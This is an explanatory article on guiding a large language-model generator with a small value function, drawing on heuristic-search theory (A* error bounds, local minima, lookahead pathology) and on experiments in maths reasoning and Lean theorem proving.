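# Guiding a strong generator with a weak value function: what heuristic-search theory predicts and what experiments show

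## What does it mean to guide a strong generator with a weak value function?

Value-guided search is a way to get better answers from a large language model without retraining it. As the model writes its answer piece by piece, a second model, usually much smaller, scores several possible continuations at each point, and a search procedure focuses computation on those with good scores. Developers use the method mostly on problems with long solutions, such as competition mathematics, programming and planning, where a single attempt often goes wrong partway through.

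Guiding a generator with a value function is an older idea than language models. Programs of the 1950s and 1960s that played board games or planned routes combined a list of legal moves with a rough estimate of how promising each position was, and the theory of heuristic search developed around such estimates. With language models, the model that proposes the moves can now be far more capable than the one that scores them.

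### The tree, the generator and the guide

All the texts a model could write in reply to one prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt, each branch adds a step, and each leaf is a finished answer. A step can be a single token (a word or word fragment), a line of reasoning, or a block of several thousand tokens. The number of steps from root to leaf is the horizon, *H*. Only some leaves are correct answers, and the goal of the search is to find one.

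The Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, gives a small example of the tree. The player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each once, with the four basic operations. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) splits the game into three steps, each an equation that replaces two numbers with one. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4 and 10), then 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving 4 and 6), then 4 × 6 = 24. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13 instead leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

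The large model is the generator. For any partial output *s* it supplies a probability π(*a* | *s*) for each possible next step *a*, and sampling from these probabilities grows the tree. The small model is the guide. It supplies one number per partial output, V̂(*s*), as an estimate of the true value:

V(*s*) = the probability that π, continuing from *s*, ends in a correct answer.

If the generator makes 100 attempts from 4, 4 and 10, and 30 of them reach 24, the true value of that position is about 0.3. The true value of 10, 13 and 13 is 0 for any generator, because those numbers cannot make 24.

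Computing V exactly is infeasible for realistic tasks, so developers estimate it from samples. They take a partial output *s*, let a model finish it, and record *r* = 1 if the finished answer is correct and *r* = 0 if it is wrong. Then they fit V̂ by regression, adjusting its parameters to minimise the average of (V̂(*s*) − *r*)² over many such pairs. For a fixed *s*, the prediction that minimises the squared error is the mean of the recorded values, which is the success rate. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, V̂ would therefore converge on V. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why V̂ differs from V in practice: the model may be unable to represent V, the optimisation may stall, and the samples are finite.

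In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this recipe to about 45,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they generated 14 solutions with models of four sizes, cut each solution at four random points, and had one small model write a new ending from each cut. This gave 56 labelled endings per problem and, after filtering, 2.5 million in all. They labelled the endings correct, wrong or unfinished and trained a classifier on them instead of minimising squared error. The classifier's probability for "correct" still estimates the same quantity.

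A guide of this kind is an outcome value model. Process reward models instead estimate whether each step is correct. In the puzzle, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct but cannot lead to a solution, so a good outcome value model scores it near 0, while a model that grades only correctness could score it near 1. In practice the two kinds overlap, because some developers label each step by sampling completions from it, which makes the label depend on the chance of success. *Merge and Guide* (2025), which concerns steering the style and content of ordinary text, says that process reward models work mainly where steps have clear boundaries, as in mathematics and code. Reward models trained only on complete answers predict poorly from partial ones.

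### One puzzle, three searches

Best-of-*N* uses the guide to score only complete attempts, not the partial ones inside the tree. The generator writes *N* complete attempts at the puzzle, say four, the guide scores each one, and the procedure returns the highest scorer. If all four happen to open with 4 + 9 = 13, which is a dead end, the procedure returns a wrong answer whatever the scores are.

Beam search uses the guide after every step. Suppose the generator proposes the openings 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 + 9 = 13, the guide scores them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the beam keeps two. The procedure drops the third opening, has the generator continue each of the other two in several ways, scores the results, and again keeps the best two. Yao and colleagues kept five candidates per step and used the language model itself as the guide, prompting it to rate each position as "sure", "maybe" or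 "impossible". In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the beam holds four partial solutions and the generator extends each in 4, 8 or 12 ways, so a process reward model has to rank 16, 32 or 48 candidates at a time. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* that once the procedure has dropped the right beginning, accurate scores at all later steps cannot bring it back.

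A low early score is less damaging in Monte Carlo tree search, where it delays a branch but need not eliminate it. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for the Game of 24 and other tasks. The search runs in rounds, each starting at the root and following branches down to an unexpanded position. At each fork, it favors branches with higher average scores, higher generator probabilities and fewer earlier visits, so that it also tries neglected branches. The generator then proposes next steps from there, the guide scores them, and the search uses the scores to update the running average at each position along the path. Suppose the opening 13 − 9 = 4 has a single score of 0.5, and a later round that looks one step deeper, at 10 − 4 = 6, returns 0.9. The opening's average rises to (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7, and further rounds will go there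 more often. When the rounds run out, the search picks a first step according to the visit counts, moves there, and starts again.

These options cover most of the published experiments, though some methods draw the next step at random, weighted by the guide's score.

### The classical counterpart

The best-known algorithm of heuristic search is A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced for finding the cheapest path through a network. Their example is the shortest road route between two cities. For every city *n* that it has reached, A* computes

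f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*),

where g is the length of the best route found so far from the start to *n*, and h is an estimate of the distance that remains. It always continues from the city with the lowest f, and it stops when that city is the goal. For h, Hart and colleagues suggest the airline distance. A city 100 km into the journey and 200 km by air from the goal gets f = 300. One at 150 km with 120 km to go gets 270, so A* looks at that one first.

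The airline distance often underestimates the road distance but never overestimates it, because no road is shorter than a straight line. A heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost is called admissible. Hart and colleagues used the word for the algorithm, but later usage applies it to the heuristic. They proved that A* with an admissible heuristic always returns a shortest route. At any moment before A* stops, the cities it has found but not yet explored include at least one on the best route. Because h never overestimates, that city's f is at most the length of the best route. If A* has reached the goal by a longer route, the goal's f is the length of that route, so A* explores the unexplored city on the best route before it can return the longer one.

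A* is guaranteed to find a shortest route as long as h never overestimates the remaining distance, however inaccurate h is. Setting h to zero everywhere meets this condition but gives no guidance. A tighter lower bound generally speeds up the search by letting A* examine fewer cities.

Several systems have applied the formula to language models. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes versions in which g collects feedback on the steps so far and h is a learned estimate of what remains. The guarantee does not automatically carry over, because regression penalises overestimates and underestimates alike and so does not keep a learned guide on the safe side of the true value. The safe side is also often confused, because it reverses when the estimate is of the chance of success rather than of cost. Underestimating the chance of success makes a good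 position look bad, just as overestimating cost does, so the counterpart of an admissible heuristic is a guide that never scores a partial output below its true value.

### Who decides at the end

Another advantage of A* is that it can check whether it has reached the goal and compute the length of its path without the heuristic, which only affects the order in which it explores states.

Some language-model tasks also have an exact check that decides whether a solution is correct, so the value function only directs the search. In the Game of 24, as *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) defines it, a target state is a complete expression that uses each input number once and evaluates to 24, which a few lines of code can confirm. Proof checkers provide an exact check for formal mathematics, and unit tests come close to one for programs.

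In this arrangement, the guide's errors waste effort or lose answers, the two dangers that Hart and colleagues named for a badly ordered search. If a guide scores the trap 4 + 9 = 13 at 0.6 and the two good openings at 0.1, Monte Carlo tree search will spend many rounds on the remaining numbers, 10, 13 and 13, before trying another opening. A beam search of width one will follow the trap, discard both good openings and find no solution. The user doesn't receive a wrong solution in either case, because the arithmetic check would reject it.

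In the other arrangement, the guide also picks the answer. In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), an evaluator ranks partial solutions throughout a beam search, and the procedure returns the finished solution with the highest score. Wang and colleagues instead use a weighted vote, in which the guide sets how much each finished solution counts towards its answer. Different scorers can also guide the search and pick the answer. He and colleagues analyse a beam search that prunes by the generator's own probabilities and uses a separate reward model only for the final choice.

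An error can now reach the user. Suppose the generator has 4, 4 and 10 to work with, and writes 4 × 4 = 16 and then 16 + 10 = 24. The sum should be 26, but the solution has the right format and ends on the target, 24. If the guide doesn't detect the error and gives this solution the top score, the search returns it, even if another candidate is correct.

In experiments on competition mathematics, researchers use the known correct answers to label training data and grade results, but the search has no access to them. The value function can therefore still determine which answer the search returns, even though the researchers can check that answer exactly.

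### Why the guide is weak, and why people use one anyway

A guide's most visible weakness is its small size. It often has at most a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the generator, and it may be unable to solve the problems whose solutions it scores.

The guide's training data can also be narrow. Wang and colleagues removed every problem on which all 56 endings failed, roughly 10 percent of the total. This was sensible because such problems are often unanswerable or ambiguous, but it also excluded problems that were simply too hard for the small model that wrote the endings.

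The true value of a partial solution also depends on which model finishes it. A guide trained on a small model's endings estimates the chance that the *small* model will succeed from a given point. If it is used with a large generator, it estimates the wrong model's chance of success, even if its training went perfectly. For example, a position from which the small model succeeds three times in ten may be nearly certain to succeed with the large one. Whether this does harm depends on whether ranking the candidates by each model's chance of success gives the same order.

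A small guide, however, takes much less computation than having the generator grade its own steps. Self-grading requires a second query to the large model at each step, so Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, count such methods double in their compute budgets. How much a small guide saves depends on how the computation is counted. Wang and colleagues put the guide's share far below 1 percent, but their estimate treats each call to the guide as if it read a single token. Wei and colleagues count two operations per parameter for every token a model processes, so a guide with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 49 trillion operations to read a solution of 16,384 tokens, and a generator with 14 billion needs about 459 trillion to write it. The guide then adds about 11 percent, which is still modest, and it can read a whole block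 in parallel while the generator has to write it token by token.

Because the guide is separate from the generator, developers can also reuse one guide with several generators and swap either part without retraining the other. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) cites lower latency and greater flexibility as the reasons for pairing a small value model with a much larger generator. Producing training data also takes less compute when a small model writes the endings.

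Published pairings differ widely in the relative sizes of the guide and the generator. Wang and colleagues use a guide of 1.5 billion parameters to steer DeepSeek generators of 7 and 14 billion. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to guide larger models with 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on simpler writing tasks and with 1-billion-parameter Llama models on instruction-following. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) pairs a single process reward model of 7 billion parameters, built on a Mistral model for mathematics, with generators of 7 to 8 billion from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. This guide is about as large as the generators, but it is at a disadvantage because it has to judge the writing of other model families, on questions that extend to medicine and logic.

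## What does guidance error cost when a finished answer can be checked exactly?

When a finished answer can be checked exactly, guidance errors can only waste effort or make the search miss a correct answer. A* theory quantifies the wasted effort.

### A* with a heuristic that is 10 percent off

In *On the Value of Good Advice*, Dinh, Russell and Su (2007) analysed A* on an infinite tree in which every node has *d* children. The nearest solution is at depth *k*, and a solution's cost is its depth. The heuristic h estimates the number of steps from a node to the nearest solution below it, and each estimate is off by at most a fraction ε of the true number. With ε = 0.1, a node 10 steps from the nearest solution gets an estimate between 9 and 11.

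They proved that A* then finds a solution no deeper than (1 + ε)k and expands at most

2d^(2εk) + kN

nodes on the way. To expand a node is to generate its children, and *N* is the number of solutions at depths below (1 + 2ε)k. If the heuristic is also admissible, so that all its errors are on the low side, A* finds a nearest solution and the bound falls to 2d^(εk) + kN, where *N* now counts only solutions at depths below (1 + ε)k.

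When d = 10, k = 20 and ε = 0.1, a blind search must visit about 10²⁰ nodes. For A* with this heuristic, the exponent 2εk is 4, so the leading term is about 10⁴. With an admissible heuristic, the leading term is about 10².

The proof compares two kinds of node. A node at depth g on the path to the nearest solution has 20 − g steps to go, so its h is at most 1.1 × (20 − g) and its f = g + h never exceeds 22. Until A* finishes, one node of that path is always in its queue, and since A* expands the lowest f first, it never expands a node with f above 22. A node at depth g that leads to no solution shallower than depth 24 is at least 24 − g steps from a solution. Its h is therefore at least 0.9 × (24 − g) and its f at least 21.6 + 0.1g, which exceeds 22 when g is greater than 4. A* therefore expands no such node below depth 4, and a tree with ten children per node has about 10⁴ nodes down to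 that depth. Below it, A* expands only nodes on paths to solutions shallower than depth 24. There are *N* of these paths, with fewer than *k* further nodes on each, which gives the term kN. An admissible heuristic lowers the limit on f from 22 to 20, and the same arithmetic then stops the search at depth 2.

The search still grows exponentially with the length of the solution, but more slowly. At k = 200, a search with a 10 percent error can take up to 10⁴⁰ expansions.

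The term *kN* matters little when solutions are rare. Suppose every node has the same small probability of being a solution, chosen so that the nearest solution tends to lie near depth *k*. Then *N* grows at about the same rate as d^(2εk). But when many solutions are slightly longer than the best one, *kN* can be far larger than the rest of the bound.

### Where the errors fall

The upper bounds hold for any pattern of errors within the limit, and Dinh and colleagues also looked for the worst patterns. For randomly placed solutions, they built a heuristic that overestimates the distance at nodes close to a solution and underestimates it everywhere else. A* therefore turns away from each solution as it gets close and returns to less promising parts of the tree, expanding at least d^(2εk − 2(1+ε)√k)/8 nodes with high probability. An admissible heuristic that underestimates the distance by the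 full fraction ε at every node leads to at least d^(εk − 2√k)/6 expansions. For very deep trees, changing the sign of the errors near the solutions roughly squares the number of expansions. These lower bounds are uninformative for shallow trees because, at ε = 0.1, their exponents become positive only at depths of about 120 and 400, respectively.

With a contrived set of solutions, one overestimate can make A* do almost as much work as blind search. Let d = 10, k = 20 and ε = 0.1 again. All solutions shallower than depth 22 lie under a single child of the root, *u*. Under the other nine children, every node at depth 22 is a solution and no shallower node is. The heuristic is 10 percent too high at *u* and 10 percent too low everywhere else. Since *u* is 19 steps from a solution, its h is 20.9 and its f is 21.9. A node at depth g under one of its siblings has f = g + 0.9 × (22 − g) = 19.8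 + 0.1g, which stays below 21.9 down to depth 20. A* expands all 10²⁰ of those nodes before it tries *u*. The upper bound allows this because *N* includes the vast number of solutions at depth 22. For general d, k and ε, this construction makes A* expand at least d^((1+ε)k − 2) nodes.

If the heuristic were 10 percent too low at *u* as well, it would be admissible, and A* would need at most about 220 expansions if only one short solution lies under *u*. The error at *u* is the same size in both cases, and the heuristic is identical at every other node.

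The placement of errors can therefore matter far more than their size, but this example depends on two unusual conditions. The first is the arrangement of the solutions. Dinh and colleagues proved that when solutions are random, no pattern of errors within the limit is likely to make A* expand more than 16k⁴d^(2εk) nodes. The second is that A* takes path length into account. A search that ordered nodes by h alone would start with a sibling of *u*, follow a path along which h falls by 0.9 at every step, and reach a solution at depth 22 after 22 expansions. That solution would be two steps longer than the best one, which makes no difference for most language-model tasks.

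### Errors of a single step

An error of 10 percent grows with the distance to the goal. If the error instead stays small and constant, the number of nodes A* expands grows only linearly with the length of the solution, as Ira Pohl showed in 1977. His proof assumes a single goal and only one route to each state. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2007) showed that common planning problems violate these assumptions and that A* can need exponentially many expansions even with an error of one step.

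Helmert and Röger's clearest example is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. Picking up a ball, dropping one and changing rooms each count as one action. With four balls, the shortest plan has 11 actions and the robot can reach 256 states. They assumed a heuristic equal to the exact number of remaining actions minus a constant *c*, or zero if the result is negative. With c = 1, A* must expand at least 125 of the 256 states, and with c = 3 at least 246. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 actions. A* must then expand at least 5,046,269 of about 10.1 million states with c = 1, and all but 34 of them with c = 3.

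This happens because the balls are interchangeable. The robot takes two per trip, and there are about 82 billion ways to divide 16 balls into an ordered series of pairs, all of which give a shortest plan. Almost any state with an even number of balls in each room lies on one of these plans. At such a state, the actions so far plus the true number remaining add up to exactly 47, so a heuristic that is one too low gives f = 46. A* must expand every state with f = 46 before it can stop, because any of them might lead to a plan of 46 actions. States with an odd number of balls in each room lie on plans of 49 actions, so an error of three gives them f = 46 and A* must expand them too.

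Any task with independent parts has the same property, because a solver can interleave the parts in many orders. The objects don't need to be symmetric either. Helmert and Röger studied a Blocksworld task in which a robot arm must move the top block of a tower to the bottom. With 14 blocks and an error of one, A* must expand at least 2.6 million states.

Nearly all of this work goes into proving that no shorter plan exists. Helmert and Röger report that two leading optimal planners of the time could solve at most 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems, while planners that accept any valid plan solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. The steps of a mathematical argument can also come in many orders, and each step can be phrased in many ways. These variants add work when the user wants the shortest argument, but they give the search more acceptable answers to find when any correct argument will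 do.

### The cost of one large mistake

These results concern heuristics with errors spread over the tree. Wilt and Ruml (2011), in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, calculated what a single bad estimate costs. Suppose A* expands a node whose h is too low by an amount *e*. Below it, the search can always choose among *b* actions that each cost δ, and h never changes by more than the cost of the action taken. One step down adds δ to g and at most δ to h, so f rises by at most 2δ. The search must go down at least e/(2δ) steps before f has risen by *e* and the mistake becomes visible. That adds at least

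b^(e/2δ)

nodes, unless the branch runs into dead ends or into states that A* has already visited.

With b = 3, an error of 20 and actions that cost 1, this is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 nodes. If the actions cost 0.5, it is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The size of the error therefore matters only relative to the smallest action cost. Wilt and Ruml show that the same exponential growth occurs in greedy search, which orders nodes by h alone, and in weighted A*, which falls between A* and greedy search because it multiplies h by a constant.

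They demonstrated the effect on the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. Their heuristic adds up how far each tile is from its place and ignores that tiles block one another. For example, if tiles 14 and 15 have to swap places, one of them must first move out of the way, which increases the heuristic's estimate. If every move costs 1, moving tile 14 aside raises f by 2. If a move costs the number on the tile, it raises f by 28, and if a move costs the square of that number, by 392. Before A* makes this move, it has to try many low-cost rearrangements of the low-numbered tiles. The table gives the number of nodes each algorithm expanded.

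| Cost of moving a tile | A* | Weighted A* (weight 3) | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76,599 | 19,800 | 881 |
| Number on the tile | 482,948 | 94,301 | 36,932 |
| Square of the number | 3,575,939, no solution found | 1,699,265 | 1,156,044 |

Greedy search is the fastest in every row, but its work also grows the most, by a factor of about 1,300 between the top and bottom rows. The puzzle's positions and legal moves are the same in every row. Wilt and Ruml found that varied costs increased the work much less in grid path-finding, where different routes often meet at the same square.

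### Local minima in greedy search

Greedy search gets stuck in regions that look better than the way out of them. Wilt (2014), in *Steps Towards a Science of Heuristic Search*, defines a local minimum as a connected set of nodes from which every path to a goal passes through some node with a higher h. A greedy search that starts inside one must expand every node in it before leaving, because those nodes all come before the exit in the queue. The number of wasted expansions has no upper limit. In A*, every extra step adds to g, so a long detour eventually falls behind other paths in the queue. Greedy search ignores g, so it never leaves an infinite local minimum.

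The same thing happens at a local maximum when the guide scores the chance of success. Suppose the search can expand either of two partial solutions, a dead end scored 0.6 or a good one scored 0.4. Each node has four continuations, and the guide gives all the dead end's descendants down to six steps a score above 0.4. The search will expand 5,461 nodes before it turns to the good partial solution. The limit on output length keeps such a trap finite, but the trap can easily use up the budget.

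Wilt measured local minima in small puzzles by working backwards from the goal. In a three-by-four sliding-tile puzzle where every move costs 1, the largest minimum contained 392 nodes, and greedy search expanded 801 nodes on average. When the cost of moving a tile was one divided by its number, the largest minimum contained 51,532 nodes, and greedy search expanded 93,010 on average.

A heuristic with smaller errors can be worse for greedy search. In TopSpin, a puzzle of numbered disks on a circular track, Wilt weighted moves of some disks ten times as heavily as moves of others and compared two admissible heuristics. The first, which tracked mainly the high-weight disks, gave an average estimate of 94, against 52 for the second. Admissible heuristics never overestimate, so the higher average means a smaller average error. A* needed 411 expansions with the first heuristic and 10,607 with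 the second, but greedy search needed 961 with the first and 411 with the second. The more accurate heuristic led greedy search to line up the high-weight disks first and then left it in a local minimum. A* benefits from high estimates because they let it rule out branches, while greedy search depends on how the heuristic ranks nodes, which rank correlation captures better than average error does.

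### Differences in language-model search

The A* bounds treat all *d* children of a node alike, but a language model assigns most of its probability to a few continuations, so a search that samples from it rarely tries the others. Counts such as d^(2εk) therefore overstate the amount of search needed when the generator is good. They can also understate it when the generator almost never proposes a correct step, because even a perfect value function cannot select a step that has not been proposed.

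Most language-model tasks also require only a correct answer, not the shortest one. The main cause of the Gripper result and of the 10²⁰ expansions in the contrived tree is therefore absent. Local minima remain a problem because they delay even a search that would accept any solution.

These theorems also assume that the guide detects every dead end. In the analysis by Dinh and colleagues, a node with no solution below it is infinitely far from one, so an estimate within 10 percent of the true distance must also be infinite. Helmert and Röger note that their almost perfect heuristics likewise detect every dead end. The theorems therefore exclude the most typical error of a learned guide, which is to give a good score to a partial solution that can no longer succeed, such as the opening 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24. A guide could have a small average error and still make this mistake often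 enough to fill the search with dead ends.

The single-error bound also requires h to change gradually, but a neural network's score can jump from one step to the next. A guide might rate a flawed argument at 0.7, then drop to 0.05 one line later when the contradiction becomes explicit, in which case the mistake wastes almost no search. It might also keep the score high to the end. The theorem does not establish which is more likely. The mechanism still applies, though. A mistake wastes as much search as the generator can do below it before the guide's score falls. Steps that add text without committing to anything, such as restating the problem, correspond to cheap actions.

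The largest difference is in what the search discards. A* and greedy search keep every unexpanded node in the queue, so even the worst heuristic in these examples only delays the solution. Beam search can permanently discard the only promising partial solution because of a low score. An exact check will show that the search has failed, and the user can run it again. A second run helps if the generator proposes different steps, but if the guide consistently scores the kind of step the solution needs too low, the search will probably discard such steps again.

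### Proof search with and without a value function

Formal theorem proving is the cleanest way to test a guide when finished answers can be checked exactly. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is code. A small trusted program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Users normally build proofs from tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones.

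Several Lean provers search with a learned guide. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A single network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, so its value function closely resembles the h in A*. If a goal splits into several parts, the estimate is for the part with the longest proof. AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and never commits to an intermediate step, so an unfavorable estimate can delay a line of proof but not delete it. *HunyuanProver* (2024) uses one guide to estimate the chance of success and another to estimate the number of remaining steps. In *Aristotle* (2025), as in AlphaProof, the model that proposes tactics also computes the value function.

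More search helps AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues raised the search budget 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips. The share of past non-geometry International Mathematical Olympiad problems it solved rose from 33.2 to 43.7 percent. This gain does not isolate the value function's effect, because a longer search also gives the generator more chances to propose the right tactic.

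Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, questioned whether a value function is necessary. Their system always expands the partial proof that the generator considers most probable, with a correction so that long proofs are not at a disadvantage. It proved 70.8 percent of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, compared with 68.4 percent for HunyuanProver and 65.9 percent for InternLM2.5-StepProver, which both use a learned critic. The lead over HunyuanProver is about six problems. The three systems also differ in their generators, training data and search budgets, so the result shows that a prover can do well without a critic, but not whether BFS-Prover would do better with one. There are also alternatives to tree search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models with access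 to Lean tools now compete with specialised provers on standard benchmarks, without extra training.

*Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) directly compares proof search with and without a value model. The paper trains two existing provers, Kimina (8 billion parameters) and Goedel (32 billion), to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages. Each node in the search tree is a complete proof attempt. At each step, the search either has the prover write a new proof from scratch or picks an earlier failed attempt for it to repair. One version makes this choice uniformly at random. The other uses a value model trained to prefer attempts closer to a verified proof, and to prefer a fresh start over failures that never led to one. Both versions use the same prover and the same number of attempts.

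On PutnamBench, a set of 660 university competition problems, the value model raised the number solved with 256 attempts per problem from 104 to 110 for Goedel and from 21 to 25 for Kimina. Over four benchmarks and three budgets on PutnamBench, guided search did better in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two, and lost one by one problem. Its advantage was clearest on hard problems. Among the 38 miniF2F problems that Goedel had not solved in 64 direct attempts, guided search solved 10 and random search solved 7.

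These gains are consistent but small, and a difference of a few problems could be luck. Repairing proofs helped much more. The original Goedel prover solved 41 PutnamBench problems with 256 attempts when it only wrote proofs from scratch, and 86 with a budget of 184 when it could also correct its own proofs. With the retrained prover, random search over repairs solved 104 without the value model. The experiment also provides little evidence about very weak guides, because Li and colleagues built each value model from the prover it guides. Both provers are small by current standards, and the strongest systems on the same leaderboard solve nearly all the problems with much larger budgets.

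The design also limits how much harm a bad value model can do. The search picks each attempt with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so any attempt can still be picked. If the highest and lowest scores in the tree differ by 2, the lowest-scored attempt is at least e⁻² (about 13.5 percent) as likely to be picked as it would be under uniform random selection. This fits the results, in which the value model sometimes helped and never did serious harm.

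*VERITAS* (2026) describes a riskier arrangement. When Lean rejects a proof, the system keeps the part before the first error as a starting point for further search, provided Lean confirms that part. A critic then scores these starting points, and the system drops those the critic considers infeasible. If the critic is wrong about one, the search loses every proof that continues from it, though it may still prove the theorem another way. Lean cannot correct this mistake because it only checks the proofs that the search submits.

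## When does looking further ahead make decisions worse?

A search that must commit to a step before it reaches a finished answer can use the guide to score the possible next steps directly, or it can look further ahead first. With *h*-step lookahead, it examines the possible sequences of the next *h* steps, scores the states where they end, and takes the first step of the best sequence. Deeper lookahead takes more computation and has long made chess programs stronger. In some trees, however, it makes the chosen step worse on average, an effect called lookahead pathology.

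### Why depth should help

The standard guarantee for lookahead comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards. There, the value of a state is the sum of the rewards that follow it, and a reward *t* steps away counts γ^t times its size. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the guide's score for every state is within ε of the best value achievable from there. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that small errors of this kind cannot lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. As *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) states the result, a program that always takes the step that looks best one step ahead loses at most

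2γε/(1 − γ)

compared with perfect play. At each decision, the guide can overrate the worse of two next states by ε and underrate the better one by ε. A wrong choice therefore costs at most 2ε, or 2γε when discounted by one step. The program can repeat the mistake at every later step, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ).

The bound for deeper search follows from this one. Each level of search replaces a state's score with the best available sum of the next reward and γ times the next state's score. The reward is exact and the factor γ shrinks the rest, so the largest possible error falls from ε to γε. Looking *h* steps ahead is the same as looking one step ahead with scores that *h* − 1 levels of search have already improved, and those scores are off by at most γ^(h−1)ε. Putting this error into the one-step bound gives

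2γ^h ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound on the loss falls from 1.8 at depth one to about 0.7 at depth ten. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to programs that also have an imperfect model of the results of their actions. Text generation does not have that problem, because the result of adding a step to a partial output is known.

Text generation also has no discount, since a correct answer is worth as much after 200 steps as after 20. With γ = 1, searching one level deeper doesn't reduce the largest possible error, ε, and a wrong choice can lose 2ε of value at any depth. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a limit of 2Hε/h, which improves with search depth *h*, for undiscounted problems with a fixed horizon *H*. But there, ε is the noise added each time the algorithm computes values from those *h* steps later, and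 a larger *h* means fewer such computations. An outcome value model learns directly from finished attempts, so it has no such chain of computations to shorten.

The bound is also very loose for this kind of guide. If the generator succeeds three times in ten from some position, a search that picked every step perfectly could succeed every time. A guide that correctly estimates the generator's success rate as 0.3 would then be 0.7 below the best achievable value.

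Without a discount, searching deeper improves the guarantee only if the guide is more accurate near the end. This is often plausible. In the Game of 24, for example, a position with two numbers left is much easier to judge than one with four. If the guide's error is at most 0.2 with ten steps to go and at most 0.05 with two steps to go, searching eight steps ahead from the first point lowers the bound on the guide's error from 0.2 to 0.05.

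### How false alarms multiply

The bounds describe the worst case and ignore how often errors occur. Suppose a guide labels each partial output either promising or unpromising. It mislabels a dead state (one that can no longer lead to a correct answer) as promising 5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. Every state has eight continuations, and the search treats a branch as promising if any continuation in it gets that label.

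Suppose the guide has a 5 percent chance of labeling a dead continuation as good. One step into a dead branch, there are eight continuations, all dead, and the probability that at least one is labeled good is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 percent. Two steps in, there are 64, and the probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 percent. Because the search acts on the best label it finds, looking deeper makes it more likely to choose a dead branch, even though the guide is as accurate as before. The same overestimation bias arises when a search picks the best of many candidates at a single level.

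The extra depth makes live branches look only slightly better, because they already looked promising. Suppose the guide also mislabels 5 percent of live states as dead, and every live state has exactly one live continuation. A program must choose between a live and a dead branch, and tosses a coin if they look equally good. It chooses correctly 95 percent of the time if it uses the guide's labels directly, 81 percent if it looks one step ahead, and 52 percent if it looks two steps ahead.

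If the guide misjudges either all of a dead branch or none of it, the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent at every depth. Real guides probably fall between this case and fully independent errors. A flawed argument that scores well at one line will often score well at the next, because the two partial outputs share nearly all their text. This dependence limits the harm from lookahead, but also the benefit, because a deeper search repeats the same misjudgement.

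### The minimax paradox

Researchers first found lookahead pathology in two-player games. Programs for chess and similar games traditionally use minimax, which searches to a fixed depth, scores the positions there with an evaluation function, and passes the scores back up the tree. It takes the highest score at the program's turns and the lowest at the opponent's. Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered trees in which deeper minimax search leads to worse moves.

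A board-splitting game invented by Judea Pearl shows the effect. The board is a square grid with winning and losing cells placed at random. One player cuts it vertically into equal parts and keeps one, the other cuts that part horizontally and keeps one, and so on until a single cell decides the game. A natural evaluation function is the share of winning cells left on the board. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compares this game with a variant in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same value. Each branch of the variant's game tree carries a random +1 or −1, and a cell wins if the numbers on the path to it add up to more than zero, so cells that share most of their path usually have the same value.

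The table gives the percentage of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, from 3,200 simulated games with five options per move and seven moves left.

| Search depth | Independent cells | Similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4 | 96.9 |
| 2 | 56.6 | 99.2 |
| 3 | 55.9 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 99.6 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 99.8 |

With only two options per move, deeper search helped in the first game too, raising the share of correct choices from 76.2 percent at depth one to 81.1 percent at depth five. Nau proved that, with enough options per move, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all moves receive the highest possible score, so the program has to choose at random. This result applies to any evaluation function that has some minimum probability of giving any position that score, provided the scores depend on one another only to a limited extent.

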